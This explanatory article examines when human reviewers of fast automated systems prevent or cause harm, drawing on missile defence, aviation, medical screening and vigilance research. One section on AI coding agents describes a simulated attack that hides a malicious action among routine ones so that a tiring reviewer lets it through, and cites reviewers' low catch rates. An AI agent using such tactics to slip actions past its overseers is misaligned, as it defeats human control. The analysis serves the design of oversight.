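# When a human reviewer in a fast automated loop helps or harms: the evidence

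## What is a human reviewer in a fast automated loop supposed to do?

A human reviewer's job is to approve, veto, stop or correct what an automated system does. Organisations use human reviewers even where the system acts within seconds, as missile batteries, trading software and AI coding agents do. In March 2003, the crew of a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait saw a radar symbol for an anti-radar missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and killed the two airmen in a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base (British Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004).

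Whether human reviewers in fast automated loops usually prevent more harm than they cause is an empirical question. The answer depends partly on what the reviewer is supposed to do, because "human oversight" can mean several different jobs.

### The roles, and what happens if the person does nothing

A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself unless a person intervenes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the Patriot missile system can run either way. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies threatening targets, but a user has to engage them. In automatic mode, it fires by itself at anything that meets set parameters, though a person can halt the engagement. If the crew hesitates, a missile launches only in automatic mode.

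Across weapons, finance, medicine, transport and software, the jobs come down to about five.

| Role | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Answers an approval prompt, a request that pauses one proposed action until a person accepts or rejects it | The action waits |
| Vetoing in a short window | Cancels one action before a deadline | The action goes ahead |
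| Pulling a stop switch | Halts the whole system | Every action continues, harmful or not |
| Taking over control | Does the task in the machine's place | The machine carries on or, if it has disengaged, nobody is in control |
| Checking afterwards | Examines finished actions, singly or in bulk | The action stands, and the fault remains for next time |

None of these defaults is safe in every setting. Waiting does little harm when a coding agent is about to delete a folder, but it may get people killed when a real missile is a minute away. A stop switch helps only if the system has a safe state, in which it can wait without doing further harm. Trading software more or less has one, since it can stop sending orders. The pilot of an aircraft in a dive has to take over and fly because the aircraft has no safe state.

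Taking over is the most demanding role, because the person must already understand the situation when the moment comes. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, also warns against assuming that a machine will hand over when it can't handle a situation. A system can register high uncertainty and still carry on because nobody built it a way to defer. Checking afterwards can't undo a missile launch, but the reviewer isn't under time pressure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, calls one version of this systemic oversight, in which people watch a system's behaviour over many tasks and then retrain or redesign it.

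The default on paper can differ from the default in practice. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was built to ask its user before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. An approval prompt that someone accepts by reflex works much like a veto window that nobody uses. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements like this, in which a person formally decides but in effect passes along the machine's choice.

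Reviewers also differ in how much of a decision they can change. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) treat the person as an "oracle", computing theory's term for an outside source that a program can query, and sort arrangements by what the person's answers can change. They use a route planner as an example. In trivial monitoring, the planner offers one route, and the driver can only accept it or end the process. In endpoint action, it offers several routes and the driver picks one. In involved interaction, the driver might type "I want to visit my sibling" and answer questions until the program suggests, say, the train. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each exchange is another chance to notice a problem, though they grant that it makes the outcome harder to predict. A loop that runs in seconds rarely leaves time for such exchanges,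 and most reviewers of fast systems can do little more than say no.

### Reasons for putting a person there

*Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists nine reasons why a regulator might want a person involved, from correcting errors to preserving jobs. Three of them matter most for fast systems.

The reviewer's most obvious job is to catch factual errors, such as the machine mistaking a jet for a missile. The reviewer also supplies judgement when the machine works as designed but still gives the wrong answer. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that rates the risk of a medical treatment by assuming, reasonably, that blood transfusions are available. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions can correct the rating.

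Carrying responsibility is a different job because it means answering for harm after it happens. A person can do this without preventing any accidents. Having a person in the loop also doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held to account. US investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and the American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that nobody had faced charges or discipline. Someone who had no real power over the outcome can also get the blame, which Chiodo and colleagues call scapegoating.

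Crootof and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether a human reviewer improves a system without knowing what the reviewer is supposed to do. A reviewer whose task is to slow decisions down may do it perfectly without changing their accuracy. Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely or less severe. By that measure, a reviewer who only carries responsibility adds nothing, unless the prospect of blame makes the reviewer or their employer more careful.

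### Terms for measuring review

- The time budget is the time between the moment a reviewer could first notice a problem and the moment it is too late to act. The Patriot crew's was about a minute.
- The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops. Someone who blocks 9 of 10 dangerous commands has a catch rate of 90%.
- The false-stop rate is the share of harmless or necessary actions that a reviewer wrongly stops. Someone who blocks 5 of every 100 harmless commands has a false-stop rate of 5%.
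- The base rate is the share of all the actions before the reviewer that are in fact harmful. One dangerous command in 1,000 makes a base rate of 0.1%.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, in place of one's own check. A driver who does not brake because the car gave no warning shows it.
- Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to warnings or approval prompts after many that did not matter. A programmer who approves the fiftieth prompt of the day unread has it.
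- Independent information is evidence available to the reviewer that does not come from the system under review. A data link to headquarters, which the Patriot battery lacked, would have been one source.

A catch rate is meaningful only alongside a false-stop rate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that a checker who rejects everything detects every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that review recommendations, describes a less extreme case in which a reviewer catches 99% of errors but also stops 58% of good recommendations. The study also records whether the reviewer named the rule that the error broke, since a reviewer who suspects everything will sometimes be right by accident.

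The trade between the two rates has an exact form. In the model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the reviewer sees a noisy summary of each action. The summary centres on zero if the action is sound and on some larger value b if it is faulty, and the noise shrinks as the amount of evidence, I, grows. If the reviewer holds the false-stop rate at α, then

catch rate = 1 − Φ(a − b√I), where a = Φ⁻¹(1 − α)

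and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose b√I equals 2. A reviewer who accepts a false-stop rate of 5% catches about 64% of the faults. By accepting 20% instead, the same reviewer raises the catch rate to about 88% on the same evidence. Doubling the evidence also gets to about 88%, with the false-stop rate still at 5%. Suspicion buys catches at the price of false stops, and better information buys them without that price.

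In the model, I is the sum of baseline evidence, human skill multiplied by the number of inspection steps, and the contribution of an automated checker. A short time budget lowers I because it allows fewer steps. The terms can be added only because the model assumes the sources are independent, so rechecking the machine's own display is worth much less than calling someone with a different radar.

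### Compared with what?

A reviewer who stops an action helps only if that action would otherwise have caused harm. The reviewer should therefore be compared with the same system without a reviewer, or with another safeguard in the reviewer's place. The useful measure is how many harmful actions the reviewer stops that the other safeguards would have let through. If a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, would have contained a destructive command anyway, a reviewer who rejects the command prevents no additional harm.

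Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rough comparison of the first sort. Its MIDAS program accused people of benefit fraud and began to garnish their wages with no human involvement, and a later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that 44% were wrong when a person had reviewed the case. Human review plausibly reduced errors, but the size of the reduction is less certain because the cases that reached a person may have differed from the rest. Even if review helped, an error rate of 44% is still poor.

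Anthropic made the other comparison, between a person and a rival safeguard. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, as the programmer Simon Willison explains, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary approval prompt, and the vendor running the test recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode, in which a classifier screens commands in the user's place, caught 89%. A full comparison would also need to measure how often each one stops safe commands, and how many of the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier missed a person would have stopped.

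### Why collected cases mislead

Comparisons like these are scarce, and most arguments about human review rest on an unrepresentative sample of cases. Investigators study crashes in detail, but faults that a crew notices and handles get less scrutiny. For a NASA assessment, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) interviewed pilots and air traffic controllers. They found a cultural barrier to reporting such episodes, because the people involved felt they were simply doing their job.

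Pilots step in to manage a malfunction far more often than human error contributes to an accident. Accident analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, while observers on ordinary flights find that pilots step in to manage a malfunction on about 20% of them. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from the pilots' union ALPA, reports how the NASA researchers Holbrook and Null applied those percentages to ten years of worldwide jet traffic. There were about 629,000 successful flights for each accident, and 20% of those is about 126,000 flights with an intervention. Dividing by 0.8, to count only the accidents that involved human error, gives about 157,000 interventions for every such accident.

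The union has a stake in that number, which also lacks a comparison with what would have happened if the crews had done nothing. It counts every malfunction that a crew handled as a flight kept safe, but many of those flights would presumably have ended harmlessly anyway. The number is still a fair indication of how little of a pilot's work appears in accident files.

Holbrook and colleagues compare the problem to one the statistician Abraham Wald faced in the Second World War. Allied planners mapped the bullet holes on returning aircraft and intended to add armour where the holes clustered. Wald saw that planes hit elsewhere had not come back. Accident files have the opposite gap because they include the aircraft that crashed and leave out those that landed. Counting accidents for longer does little to fix this. At a rate of one fatal accident in ten million operations, the effect of a safety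 measure can take up to six years to show in the statistics, and by then thousands of other things have changed.

Selection can also make human reviewers look better than they are. People retell dramatic saves for decades, but not the times someone halted a harmless process and delayed everyone by twenty minutes, so false stops go missing from the record, as do routine saves.

Hindsight also distorts how reviewers are judged. The Patriot crew followed the rules of engagement that applied to them. If the symbol on their screen had been correct, the same decision, made in the same time on the same evidence, would have been counted as a save. Holbrook and colleagues found that existing schemes for classifying operators' behaviour routinely make this mistake, calling conduct good when the outcome was good. It would be fairer to judge reviewers by what they could have known in the time available,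 and by how the same way of deciding would fare over many alarms, true and false.

### Which evidence to trust

For the question of whether a reviewer reduces harm, the kinds of evidence rank roughly like this:

1. Randomised trials in real work. Chance decides which cases or workers get the reviewer, or the warning, so that the groups do not differ systematically in anything else. They are hard to run where errors are rare and deadly.
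2. Controlled experiments. Researchers plant the errors and so know the right answers, which lets them count catches and false stops alike. The cost is realism: a paid tester has less to lose than someone working on their own files, and planted errors may turn up far more often than real ones.
3. Usage data, meaning records of what people approved, overrode or ignored. These are real and plentiful, but they seldom show who was right. In one analysis that Holbrook and colleagues discuss, only 12.4% of more than 10 million flights fully kept to the published height and path on arrival. The tracks alone could not show how many of the others were avoiding a storm.
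4. Accident inquiries. They lack a count of the times when the same arrangement worked, and they begin from a known bad outcome.
5. Anecdotes. They establish that something can happen, often on the word of a person with a stake in the story.

An accident inquiry is better evidence than a large trial for explaining how a review failed. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado identified eight contributory factors, including loose criteria for what counted as a missile, training that neglected false alarms, and a fault in the jet's own identification equipment. A trial of a thousand crews might have measured their error rate very well without revealing any of these factors.

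## When does adding a reviewer reduce expected harm?

A reviewer reduces expected harm when they prevent more loss than they cause through wrongful stops, delay and labour. The comparison is simple algebra, but some of the inputs are hard to estimate.

### The break-even condition

Let p be the base rate, h the catch rate and f the false-stop rate. Let L be the average loss from a harmful action that goes ahead, C the loss from stopping a harmless one, and D the average loss from delay and labour for each action reviewed. L, C and D must be in the same unit, such as dollars or lives.

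Without a reviewer, every harmful action goes ahead, so the expected loss per action is

p·L

With a reviewer, some harmful actions still get through, some harmless ones stop, and every action carries the cost of review. The expected loss becomes

p·(1 − h)·L + (1 − p)·f·C + D

The reviewer is worth having if the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

p·h·L > (1 − p)·f·C + D

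The benefit on the left shrinks in proportion to the base rate, but the burden of review on the right hardly changes, because the reviewer has to check every action and nearly all of them are harmless. Reviewing for rare harms is therefore worthwhile only if each harm is very severe or each review adds very little burden.

People are also poor at judging the base rate. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) summarises research showing that people often neglect base rates. They tend to treat one in 100,000 and one in 100 million as much the same, although the two differ by a factor of 1,000 in the formula.

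### An example with 10,000 actions

Suppose a coding agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 2% of the harmless ones would stop 9 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones, so only about 4% of the stops would be correct.

That may still be worthwhile. Suppose a harmful action costs $10,000, a wrongful stop costs $50 in lost time, and each review costs 50 cents in labour. The first row of the table shows the result. The other rows lower the catch rate to 0.14, about what Anthropic's paid testers managed. All the figures are invented, and the dollar amounts are rounded.

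| Catch rate | False-stop rate | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Loss prevented | Wrongful stops | Labour | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 9 | 200 | $90,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | +$75,000 |
| 0.14 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 200 | $14,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.14 | 0.002 | 1.4 | 20 | $14,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | +$8,000 |

The careful reviewer saves more than they cost if a harmful action costs more than about $1,670. For a reviewer who catches 14% of harmful actions, the threshold rises to about $10,700.

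The last row is probably closer to someone who approves by habit, since a reviewer who barely looks will stop few actions, whether harmful or harmless. Such a reviewer can still be worth a little money, but they let through 86% of the harm, which is a poor result if they are the main safeguard.

### Why a second check may add little

The example assumes that nothing else would have stopped the harmful actions. Most real systems have other safeguards, so the calculation should count only the harmful actions that the reviewer stops and the other safeguards would miss.

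Suppose an automated filter sits in front of the careful reviewer and stops 89% of harmful actions. About 1.1 of the original 10 now reach the reviewer, who catches 0.99 of them and prevents about $9,900 of loss. The wrongful stops and the labour still cost about $15,000. With no change in skill, the reviewer now produces a net loss of about $5,000 instead of a gain of $75,000, because the filter lowered the base rate of harmful actions.

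Even this calculation assumes that the person catches 90% of what the filter missed. For any two checks, the share of harmful actions that gets past both is

miss rate of the first × share of those misses that the second also misses

If the errors are independent, the second factor is the second check's usual miss rate, so checks that miss 10% and 20% together miss 2%. If the second check misses everything the first one misses, the pair still misses 10%.

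Errors overlap when both checks use the same evidence, as the Patriot crew and their missile system did, or when the same cases are hard for both. Sheridan and Nadler recommend redundancy, sometimes with two or more people working in parallel, but add that this does not always work. They also cite people's known bias toward treating highly correlated events as independent, which makes the problem harder to see.

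Even with independent errors, there is a ceiling on what a pair can do. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) expresses it through sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well an observer can tell harmful cases from harmless ones, in units of the noise in what they see. The combined sensitivity of person and machine is at most

√(d′ of the person² + d′ of the machine²)

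A reviewer who is much less sensitive than the machine adds very little. A person with a sensitivity of 1 can raise a machine's sensitivity from 3 to only about 3.2, even if they weigh its output perfectly against their own impression, whereas two partners who each have a sensitivity of 2 can reach about 2.8 together.

The machine's settings also affect what the person can add. Sorkin and Woods's *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985) modelled the person and the alarm as two noisy channels whose errors partly overlap. Designers usually set an alarm at the threshold that is best for the alarm alone, but in the model this is not the best threshold for the pair. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* also concludes from this work that a person with an alarm may do better than a person without one only if the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. That is difficult to achieve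 when hazards are rare, because keeping misses low then means accepting many false alarms.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

Sometimes the choice is between a person and a machine, with no room for both. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, applied expected-value theory to that choice. Their method needs the miss and false-alarm rates of the human and of the machine, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. If only errors cost anything, the person is the better choice when

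p·L·(h of the person − h of the machine) > (1 − p)·C·(f of the person − f of the machine)

So the person's extra catches have to be worth more than their extra false stops cost. Suppose a machine catches only 80% of harmful actions but wrongly stops just 0.1% of harmless ones. Over the 10,000 actions, the careful reviewer catches one more harmful action than the machine, worth $10,000, and makes about 190 more wrongful stops, which cost about $9,500. That is a gain of about $500 before labour, but a loss of about $4,500 after paying $5,000 for the reviewer's time.

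In extreme cases, a person with some skill can still add nothing. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a plant where an alert tells the control-room operator that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. If the operator agrees, the probability that the container is empty is 0.99997. An unnecessary trip to check costs 750 Israeli shekels on average, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. The expected cost is therefore about 750 shekels for checking and a small fraction of one shekel for trusting the alert.

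The operator should also start the cleaning even when they suspect that the alert is false. At those costs, checking is worthwhile only if the chance that milk remains exceeds about 13%. The operator's doubt does not raise the chance that far, because the alert is much more reliable than their own impression. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* therefore puts the operator's share of responsibility at zero. The plant could connect the alert directly to the cleaning system and get the same results, as long as the alert stays that reliable.

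### When waiting is expensive

D was 50 cents of labour for the coding agent, but in missile defence it is mainly the chance that the missile arrives while the reviewer is still deciding.

In another invented case, a ship's missile system proposes to fire at approaching objects. One in 20 is an airliner with 200 people aboard, and the rest are missiles that would each kill 40 of the ship's crew if they got through. A reviewer with a catch rate of 0.9 and a false-stop rate of 0.02 must approve each shot. Per proposed shot, the reviewer saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 200 = 9 lives on airliners. Wrongly refusing to fire leads to an average of 0.95 × 0.02 × 40 = 0.76 crew deaths per proposed shot, if the ship has no other defence.

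Ignoring delay, adding the reviewer substantially reduces expected deaths. If waiting for approval raises the chance that a real missile gets through by 22 percentage points, the deaths from delay cancel that gain. A ten-second check may raise the chance by much less than that when there is a minute left, but with only twelve seconds left it may remove nearly all the ship's chance of shooting the missile down.

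Replacing approval with a veto removes most of the delay but lowers the catch rate, because the system shoots down any airliner that the reviewer has not recognised in time to veto the shot.

The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki mathematically analyzed a case of this kind, in which an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating down the runway. Under the standard rule, the pilot should reject the take-off and brake if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, which depends on its weight, the runway and the weather. From V1 onward, the pilot should continue the take-off and then make an emergency landing.

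Inagaki (2003) explains in *Adaptive Automation* that applying the rule is harder. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and the pilot will sometimes be unable to tell, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms similar to those of an engine failure.

Delay quickly becomes dangerous near V1. In an example from Code7700 (2019), a website for pilots, starting to brake two seconds after V1 adds 500 feet to the stopping distance, and the aircraft runs off the end of the runway. Crews also sometimes continue take-offs that they should have rejected, according to Air Pilots' *Rejected Take Offs* (2025), a safety briefing.

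Inagaki's model compares the expected loss, once an alert has sounded, under different divisions of authority. It includes false alerts, a pilot who may misread the situation or hesitate, and costs for wrong and late decisions. Inagaki proved that, under these assumptions, neither full automation nor permanent human authority is best:

- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate because they cannot tell whether the engine has really failed.
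- At speeds in between, the right choice depends on the circumstances.

The same person can therefore be the right decision-maker at one moment and the wrong one a few seconds later.

Inagaki's analysis found that a pilot could keep authority throughout only if the display supported the decision directly. An "Engine failure" message leaves the pilot to work out the response, which is to stop before V1 and go after it, so Inagaki proposed showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, however, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority passed between pilot and computer.

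Leaving the person to decide when to hand over also has a drawback. Inagaki describes an experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur in which tired participants were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to use it. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes an automatic ground-collision system for combat aircraft that does not rely on that decision. The system first warns the pilot to pull up, and does nothing more if the pilot responds forcefully. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the aircraft clear.

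### How many actions one person can review

So far, each review has stood alone. In a fast loop, actions keep arriving while the reviewer is still busy with the last one.

At 30 seconds per review, one person can review 120 actions an hour. The 10,000 actions in the example would take about 83 hours. If the agent proposes 200 actions an hour, the backlog grows by 80 every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 640 actions are waiting, which is more than five hours' work. The reviewer can keep up only by cutting each review to 18 seconds, which probably lowers the catch rate.

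Waits get long even below the reviewer's limit, because actions arrive in bursts. In the standard queueing model, where arrivals are random and review times vary exponentially around an average of 30 seconds, an action waits 30 seconds on average when 60 arrive each hour. The average wait rises to 4.5 minutes at 108 an hour and 9.5 minutes at 114. At 114 an hour, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, and delay does many times more harm per action than at 60.

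Few reviewers can give the queue their full attention. In a 1978 model that Inagaki describes, Walden and Rouse treated a pilot's monitoring as a queue with a single server, which is interrupted whenever the pilot urgently needs to fly the aircraft. A programmer who writes their own code while supervising an agent is in much the same position, so their capacity is below 120 an hour.

More reviewers raise the limit, but they cost more. The other option is to send only some actions to a person. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, worked out which ones, for a person whose performance worsens as tasks pile up. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of referring a task is

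c + (1 − p)·f(w)·C + p·(1 − h(w))·L

Here w is the number of tasks the person receives in the batch, c is the fixed cost of a referral, and p is now the machine's probability estimate for that task. The machine compares the expected cost of referring each task with the expected cost of its own best guess, ranks the tasks by how much a referral would save, and refers the ones at the top. It repeats the calculation for different values of w to find how many to refer.

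One of their numerical examples assigns a loss of 12 to a missed hostile object, 8 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a referral. If the machine estimates a 2% chance that an object is hostile, treating it as harmless has an expected loss of 0.24. Referring it to a person would be worse, with a loss of at least 0.5 even if the person never made a mistake. At 40%, either verdict by the machine has an expected loss of 4.8, and this is where a person could reduce the expected loss most.

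Kaza and colleagues tested the method on people who sorted objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile under time pressure. The first experiment measured how their hit and false-alarm rates changed with load. In the second, a policy that used the machine's observations to choose referrals showed a statistically significant improvement over one that ignored them. The method depends on accurate estimates of the machine's uncertainty, because a machine with high confidence in wrong answers would not refer the tasks on which it most needs help.

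### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied a similar idea to AI agents. He labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were deliberately difficult, such as disguised deletion commands or harmless commands that looked alarming. A language model scored most of them for risk, and every action above a chosen score went to a simulated human reviewer.

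The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action sent to them during the first K reviews, where K is their capacity. After that, fatigue lowers their reliability by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore falls to 20% by the 65th review.

| Reviews before fatigue starts | Share of actions escalated, at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through, at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
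|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating 64–72% of the actions to the reviewer led to the least harm. Dangerous actions run without review if the reviewer sees too few actions, but reviewing too many harmless ones leaves less attention for the dangerous ones.

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after only 50 filler actions. A guard that escalated 26% kept the success rate at zero until about 100 filler actions, then began to fail too, so selective escalation only makes the attack take longer.

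These percentages describe a simulated reviewer whose fatigue curve Turan assumed. He says the result follows from that assumption, since any reviewer who gets worse fast enough will do better with fewer cases. Anthropic's account of users who approve prompts without much attention suggests that reviewers do get worse as cases accumulate, but it does not show how fast. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, though a real one can take a break.

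The risk labels are one author's judgement. To see how far reviewers might disagree, Turan compared three language-model personas: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these personas, whose agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona rated 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one rated 45 safe.

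The mix of actions matters even more when deciding whether to copy the 64% escalation rate. By Turan's labels, two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, which suits a stress test but is far more than in ordinary use. At the earlier example's base rate of 10 harmful actions in 10,000, escalating 64% would give one person about 53 hours of reviewing, almost all of it on harmless actions.

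## Why do people miss errors in systems they monitor?

In experiments going back to the 1940s, the attention of people keeping watch drops early, levels off and returns after a break. Turan assumed a different pattern of tiring for the simulated reviewer. Tiredness is only one of several reasons people miss errors, and some of the others affect even a fresh, well-trained reviewer.

### Attention drops within half an hour

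In 1943, the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. A pointer like a clock hand moved around a blank white face one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the watcher had to report each skip. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1% of its movements (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*).

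Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. After the first 30 minutes, people missed more skips, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the session. Those who took the break recovered fully. Shalev concludes that nobody can keep up their performance over a long watch, but the decline in the first half-hour was moderate, about 10%. In later studies with other tasks, at least half of the eventual decline came in the first 15 minutes.

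One of Mackworth's groups also had to wait for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse at the task overall, but they improved sharply after a call telling them to try harder. The interruption probably mattered more than the message. In their review *The vigilance decrement* (2025), Klein and Feltmate report that a phone call, a break or feedback could reduce or remove the decline in performance over time, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

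Psychologists still disagree about why watchers catch fewer errors over time. Watchers may become less able to tell errors from normal events, or more reluctant to report anything they are unsure of. Suppose a reviewer starts the day catching 80% of harmful actions and wrongly stopping 5% of harmless ones. If they become so reluctant that they wrongly stop only 1% of harmless actions, they will catch about 56% of harmful ones, even though they can tell the two apart as well as before. A decline in that ability could lower the catch rate just as far while the reviewer still wrongly stops 5% of harmless actions.

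Two studies from 1963 reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found that people grew more reluctant to report signals, while Mackworth and Taylor found that people became less sensitive to them. The pace of the task may explain the difference, since people responded about once a minute or less in the first study and about every five seconds in the second. Some early researchers thought that reluctance dominates when events come slowly and that sensitivity suffers more as they speed up. If so, reviewers in fast loops would be more likely to lose sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate note that researchers have recently challenged the evidence for lost sensitivity.

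People may also stop looking for a while, and during such a lapse they miss every error, however obvious. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one recent study that linked the decline to a combination of reluctance, lower sensitivity and lapses of attention. Later studies with the same method confirmed only reluctance and lapses.

The clock test is duller than most jobs, so its curve may not apply to them. Critics pointed out decades ago that close simulations of sonar and radar searches had not produced the same early drop. Reading an agent's commands gives a programmer more to think about than watching a pointer would, but the programmer also has more distractions.

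### Rare errors are easier to miss

Mackworth's watchers had to catch a signal before it passed, but people also miss rare things when they can look for as long as they like. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30% when targets appeared in 1% of them.

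Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. They added the cases slowly enough that the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases they saw showed cancer.

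The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so the signs of those seven were visible. False alarms were less common in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, but this difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the gap, because radiologists should try harder with patients than with test images. Another possible explanation is that radiologists were more willing to call a doubtful image cancer in the laboratory, because a false alarm there has no consequences, while one in the clinic sends a healthy woman for more tests. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal comparison was impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients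 had cancer.

People seem to miss a larger share of targets as the targets get rarer. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied this across millions of searches in a game whose players look for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Professional screeners may do better, since players of a game have little reason to be thorough. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same tendency in US airport screeners and in drivers looking out for hazards.

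People may miss errors for several reasons. Evans and colleagues report that people who rarely find anything come to demand more evidence and stop searching sooner. In one laboratory study, some misses were slips of the hand. Observers answered "no" too quickly and corrected the mistake when the experimenters let them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's searches for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

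Whatever the cause, reviewers seem to catch a smaller share of harmful actions as those actions become rarer. This changes the break-even calculation, which assumed that the catch rate stayed fixed as the base rate varied. A reviewer who catches 88% of errors in a test where half the cases are bad may catch a far smaller share on the job. An automated filter that removes some harmful actions before review therefore probably also makes the reviewer worse at catching the rest.

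### Predictable machines get less attention

Mackworth's participants watched a pointer without a machine's help. Most reviewers oversee a machine that does part of the watching, and its behaviour affects how closely they check it.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. Participants also had to notice any malfunction the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

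Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, and it depended on people having other work to do. When people had only the system to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They were able to check the system, but did so less when they also had to handle steering and fuel. Checking a predictable machine less often may even be sensible, and the experiment doesn't show how often an ideal operator would have checked.

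Experience does not seem to stop people from missing errors. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they do when a programmer supervises an agent while writing code.

### People follow wrong prompts and trust silence

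In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both forms of automation bias: trusting a machine's prompts, and trusting that nothing is wrong when it gives none.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction another six times. The researchers told participants that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

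Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (about 65%) of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake. Only one person followed none, and 23% followed all six.

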